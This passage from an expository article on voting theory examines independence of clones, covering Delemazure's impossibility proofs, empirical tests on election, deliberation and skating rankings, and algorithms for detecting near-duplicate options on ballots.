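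The averages of α and β over all pairs on a menu depend only on the number of options, *m*. Every ballot has *m* − 1 neighboring pairs out of *m*(*m* − 1)/2, so α averages (*m* − 2)/*m*, and a similar count gives (*m* − 2)/3 for β. On the original menu of the 100 invented voters, α is 0 for A and B, 0.45 for A and C, and 0.55 for B and C, which averages one third. With four options the average is one half, so at least one pair is ranked next to each other by at least half the voters, even if no two options have anything in common.

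Both measures come from the ballots, unlike the distances between texts that Procaccia and colleagues use to weight chatbot answers.

### Why every reasonable rule fails the strict test

The obvious way to extend independence of clones is to apply it to all pairs with α below some limit. Removing either member of such a pair must not change which outside options win, and if one member of the pair was winning, the other must take its place. Delemazure proves that no rule can meet this requirement for any limit above zero if it follows the majority when only two options are left. The proof needs three options and 2*k* + 1 voters:

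| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| *k* | *c* | *b* | *a* |
| 1 | *a* | *c* | *b* |

Options *b* and *c* are perfect clones. Only the last voter separates *a* and *b*, so α for that pair is 1/(2*k* + 1), which is as small as one likes if *k* is large enough. Some option has to win:

- If *a* wins, *b* must win once *a* is gone. But *c* beats *b* by *k* + 1 votes to *k*.
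- If *b* wins, *c* must win once *b* is gone. But *a* beats *c* by *k* + 1 to *k*.
- If *c* wins, *b* must win once *c* is gone. But *a* beats *b* by *k* + 1 to *k*.

All three cases lead to a contradiction. With three options, every pair is adjacent or one swap apart, so the proof also works for β.

A rule can fail the strict requirement without doing anything wrong. Option *a* is the Condorcet winner here, and plurality, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all elect it. If *a* withdraws, *c* should win, because a majority of one prefers it to *b*. The strict requirement would instead require *b* to win because most voters ranked it next to *a*.

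### A weaker requirement

Delemazure therefore tries requiring only that at least one of the two options can be removed without changing the result, counting a win for either as the same result. This prevents two similar options from both losing when each would win without the other. An option can still lose because of a near-duplicate that would have lost even without it.

With four or more options, instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all fail even this, however small α is. Setting *k* to 24 in Delemazure's example for instant-runoff voting gives 101 voters:

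| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| 24 | *b* | *a* | *c* | *d* |
| 24 | *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 25 | *c* | *d* | *a* | *b* |
| 2 | *a* | *d* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *b* | *d* | *a* | *c* |

Only four voters rank another option between *a* and *b*. With both on the ballot, *d* has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, and *a* beats *b* in the final round by 75 to 26. If *b* is removed, two of its ballots go to *d* instead of *a*. This gives *d* 26 ballots to *c*'s 25, so *c* is eliminated first. Its ballots all go to *d*, which then beats *a* by 51 to 50. Removing *a* instead of *b* also makes *d* win by one vote.

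The example for ranked pairs and the Schulze method also has four options. With 1,000 voters, 13 of whom separate *a* and *b*, the margins are:

| Result | Margin |
|---|---|
| *a* beats *b* | 980 |
| *b* beats *c* | 12 |
| *c* beats *a* | 8 |
| *a* beats *d* | 4 |
| *d* beats *b* | 2 |

Options *c* and *d* tie. Ranked pairs locks in the first two results, which put *a* above *c*, so it skips *c*'s win over *a* and elects *a*. Without *b*, it locks in *c*'s win over *a* and elects *c*. Without *a*, it elects *d*. The Schulze method elects the same option in each of the three cases.

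In both examples, one of the pair wins only if both are on the ballot. The near-duplicate helps the option it resembles, whereas the usual worry is that it splits that option's votes. A drafter who favored *a* would therefore want to add *b*. But both contests are extremely close. In the first example, each of the four options has between 24 and 26 first places, and in the second, no margin except the one between *a* and *b* exceeds 12 votes in 1,000.

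No one has yet shown whether any sensible rule passes the weaker test with four or more options. Delemazure suggests looking at lotteries and requiring only that an option's chance of winning change by a small amount that depends on α or β. Random dictatorship, which adopts the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot, has a property of this kind. If *x* is removed, every ballot that ranked *x* first and its near-duplicate *y* second now counts for *y*. The pair can lose only ballots that separated the two, so its combined chance of winning falls by at most α.

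### Where the weaker requirement holds

With three options, and leaving ties aside, instant-runoff voting passes the weaker test if no more than a third of the voters separate the pair. If one of the pair has the fewest first places, it is eliminated in the first round, so taking it off the ballot in advance changes nothing. If the third option has the fewest, at most a third of the voters put it first, and at most another third put it between the two similar options. The similar option that most of this middle group prefers then beats the third option head-to-head, because those voters and everyone who ranked the third option last make up at least half the electorate.

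Ranked pairs and the Schulze method pass with three options for any α, again ignoring ties. With any number of options, they and every other rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one also pass if such a winner exists, because at most one member of the pair can be the Condorcet winner and removing the other does not change the result.

Delemazure extends this to elections without a Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. With an odd number of voters, ranked pairs and the Schulze method pass the weaker test whenever the Smith set has at most three members. Delemazure cites studies finding that large elections without a Condorcet winner usually have a Smith set this small.

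These results are about how little losing options matter under such rules. The argument for Condorcet winners doesn't depend on the two options being similar. The argument also covers only removing options, whereas a drafter adds them, and a new version can create a cycle in an election that had a Condorcet winner.

### Ballots from councils, juries and ice rinks

Proofs about one-vote margins don't show how often near-duplicates matter, so Delemazure examined three collections of real rankings:

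- **Scottish local elections.** The 1,070 elections had between 3 and 14 candidates, and parties often nominated several. None contained a pair of perfect clones.
- **Deliberation groups.** These are 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, each with five people and four statements. Perfect clones appeared in 943 of them, or 36.5 percent, compared with 17.3 percent when a computer generated the rankings at random.
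- **Figure skating.** In 48 contests, seven to nine judges ranked 14 to 30 skaters. Perfect clones appeared in 22, mostly because judges agreed closely about who had skated better.

In the Scottish elections, similar candidates were often not perfect duplicates, and an average of 24 percent of voters separated even the closest pair. Of the pairs that at most 20 percent of voters separated, 99.4 percent came from the same party. Among candidates from different parties, 45 percent of voters separated the closest pair on average.

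Delemazure then removed options and recounted. The table shows how often the result met the strict requirement, with "close" meaning that some voters separated the pair, but no more than 20 percent:

| Pairs removed from | Instant-runoff | Ranked pairs | Borda | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation, perfect clones | 100% | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Deliberation, close pairs | 85% | 83% | 71% | 73% |
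| Deliberation, all pairs | 62% | 62% | 54% | 48% |
| Scotland, close pairs | 94% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Scotland, all pairs | 76% | 78% | 72% | 66% |
| Skating, close pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The caption in Delemazure's paper describes these figures as the shares of cases that break the requirement. That must be a slip, because instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs provably never break it for perfect clones, and the text presents high figures as good results.

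The rules that resist perfect clones also cope better with close ones. In the deliberation data, they failed for 15 to 17 percent of close pairs, compared with 27 to 29 percent for plurality and the Borda count. Skating contests mostly had a clear winner that any rule was likely to pick.

Neither of the other two collections resembles a national vote on idealization procedures. In a group of five, a close pair is one that exactly one person separates, and one person in five can easily change the winner. The Scottish electorates are larger, but Delemazure kept only ballots that ranked every candidate, leaving 43 to 2,905 per election out of 664 to 14,217. This excludes the ballots of voters who stopped partway down the list, where instant-runoff voting protects similar options least.

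The strict requirement also counts it as a failure when the winner is removed and a more popular rival wins instead of the near-duplicate. Another of Delemazure's tests is more relevant to adding options to a menu, because it removes only losers. Removing one losing candidate could have changed the result in 32 percent of the Scottish elections under plurality, 16 percent under the Borda count, 7 percent under instant-runoff voting and 2 percent under ranked pairs.

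Every rule met the weaker requirement for at least 90 percent of all pairs in every collection. In the deliberation data, instant-runoff voting failed it for 5 percent of pairs that two of the five people separated, but for only 3 percent of pairs that all five separated. When nobody ranks two statements together, one of them is usually near the bottom of every ballot and can be removed without affecting the result. Delemazure concludes that the requirement may be too weak to mean much in practice.

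### How different a new version has to be

No one planned the pairs in these data. A drafter can choose which setting to change, and under a points system doesn't need to make any voter separate the versions. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto, 2026) studies copies that every voter ranks next to the original. In each group of like-minded voters, the same share *p* ranks the original higher.

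If everyone ranks the copy below the original, the copy gets no first places, so it doesn't affect the result under plurality. Plurality is the only points system with this protection, apart from one that gives every position equal points. Adding the slightly worse B′ therefore changes nothing under plurality but makes B win under the Borda count. If voters disagree about which version is better, a points system can still resist the copy on a menu of up to three options, by giving 1 point for first place and 1 − *p* for second when *p* is above one half. With four or more options, no useful points system can do this, even if its designer knows *p*.

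Under instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, the drafter has to separate the versions, and the example of the 100 invented voters shows by how much. These voters prefer A to B by 65 to 35. The drafter wants to make B win by adding one new version of A, called A′. Every voter ranks all four options and keeps their existing ranking of A, B and C.

Under instant-runoff voting, B would lose a final count against A, so it has to face A′ instead and win at least 51 votes. The 35 voters who prefer B to A may provide most of these, but the other 16 must come from voters who prefer A to B and B to A′. B wins if 23 of A's supporters put A′ first, 16 of the other 22 rank B second, and C's supporters rank A′ second. C is then eliminated first, which raises A′ to 43 votes. A is eliminated next with 22, and B beats A′ by 51 to 49.

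Under ranked pairs or the Schulze method, the drafter needs a cycle in which A's win over B is the smallest. B must beat A′ by more than 30 votes, so 66 voters must prefer B to A′, and at least 31 of them must prefer A to B and B to A′. The drafter also needs 66 voters to prefer A′ to A. So about two thirds of voters must see A′ as an improvement on A, while nearly a third must dislike the change enough to prefer B to A′.

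A version without a Last Judge, the safeguard that could veto the outcome in advance, might divide voters that sharply, but changing 50 years of reflection to 51 would not. The closer the contest, the fewer divided voters the drafter needs. For B to win outright this way, the number of voters who rank B between the two versions must exceed half of A's margin over B under instant-runoff voting, and the whole margin under the other two rules. If A led B by only 51 to 49, two such voters could be enough under instant-runoff voting, and three under the other rules.

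### Finding near-duplicates in the ballots

After a vote, anyone with the complete ballots can calculate α and β for every pair. Larger groups are harder to find. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, distinguish three kinds:

- **Independent clones** are groups that at least a given number of voters rank together. Different voters may recognize different groups.
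- **Approximate clones** are groups that every voter ranks nearly together, with no more than *q* outside options mixed in.
- **Subelection clones** are the groups in a division of the whole menu that the same set of voters recognizes throughout.

Independent clones are easy to find. A computer takes each run of neighboring options on each ballot and counts how many other voters keep that run together. Deciding whether there is a group of approximate clones of a given size is NP-hard, but still quick if *q* is small. The computer picks one voter and guesses which options are the top and bottom of the group on that ballot. It then looks for another voter who ranks the possible members too far apart. At least one of the highest and lowest of them on that voter's ballot cannot belong, so the computer tries removing each in turn. It has at most *q* outsiders to remove, so it tries at most 2 to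 the power *q* combinations.

Dividing the whole menu into families is harder still. If each family has at most two members, the task is easy for independent and approximate clones but NP-hard for subelection clones. If families can have up to three members, it is NP-hard for all three kinds. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend general-purpose optimization software for practical cases. A menu of ten procedures has 1,013 possible groups of two or more, so a computer could check every one. Checking every group is infeasible for a menu with 80 versions of one procedure.

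Approval ballots need different measures because they contain no rankings. *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting* (Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2026) counts the voters who approve one of two options but not the other. Perfect clones have a count of zero, and a computer can quickly sort the options into groups of them. Tolerating even one voter's disagreement makes this sorting NP-hard.

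The count can also make two options look like near-duplicates when hardly anyone approves either, even if no voter approves both. The researchers suggest comparing only options whose approval totals fall within a certain range. They have in mind cities where residents vote on which local projects to fund. Officials could check afterwards whether one cluster of similar projects took most of the money, which might mean a well-organized group had gained more than its share.

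An audit like this finds options that voters treat alike, whether or not anyone planted them. It would flag A and B on the 100 voters' original menu, even though they are quite different procedures.

### Manipulation or information?

An added option can change the result without resembling anything on the menu. Suppose someone proposes D, which simulates a debate among moral philosophers only. B's 35 supporters like the idea of a debate and rank D second, ahead of A. Everyone else ranks D last. The Borda scores of A and B then change by exactly as much as they do when the drafter adds B′, the copy of B that loses one hour of deliberation:

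| Added option | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 115 |
| B′ | 210 | 215 |
| D | 210 | 215 |

B wins in both cases, but for different reasons. The rankings of B′ give no information about A and B, since all 100 voters place it below B. But B's supporters rank D, a quite different procedure, above A, while A's main supporters still rank B second. This is some evidence that B's camp would lose more if A won than A's camp would if B won.

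*Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, by Delemazure and co-authors, shows that, in several settings, rankings of additional options help to estimate which of two options has higher social welfare (total benefit to voters). Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect A on all three menus, so they resist the padding, but they also ignore what the voters revealed about D.

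The two cases look different in the ballots. Every voter ranks B′ next to B, whereas 45 of the 100 separate D from B, close to the average of one half for a four-option menu. The hard cases are in between, when a drafter has changed a version just enough that some voters no longer rank it next to the original.

In the instant-runoff example, 16 voters rank B between A and A′. Suppose B's supporters all prefer A to A′. A then beats A′ by 57 to 43 and still beats B and C, so it is the Condorcet winner. The voters' opinions of A′ give no reason to reject A, which loses only because A′ took some of its first-place votes. This is a bad result even if nobody intended it, and calling it manipulation seems fair if the drafter did.

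The cycle that makes B win under ranked pairs is harder to judge. About two thirds of the voters prefer A′ to A, about two thirds prefer B to A′, and 65 percent prefer A to B. Whichever of the three wins, a large majority would prefer one of the others. The voters' preferences already conflicted in this way before anyone wrote A′, and adding it to the ballot exposed the conflict. A drafter may have searched for the one setting that would do this, but the ballots would be the same if the drafter had sincerely thought A′ was an improvement.

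Independence of clones does not apply to A′ or D, because neither forms a clone set with the option it might harm or help. Berker and colleagues point to two criteria by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, immunity to spoilers and immunity to stealers, which limit the effect of added options whether or not they are clones. Neither criterion implies independence of clones or follows from it, so we can't infer from a rule's resistance to near-duplicates how it will treat a new option that voters value for its own sake.
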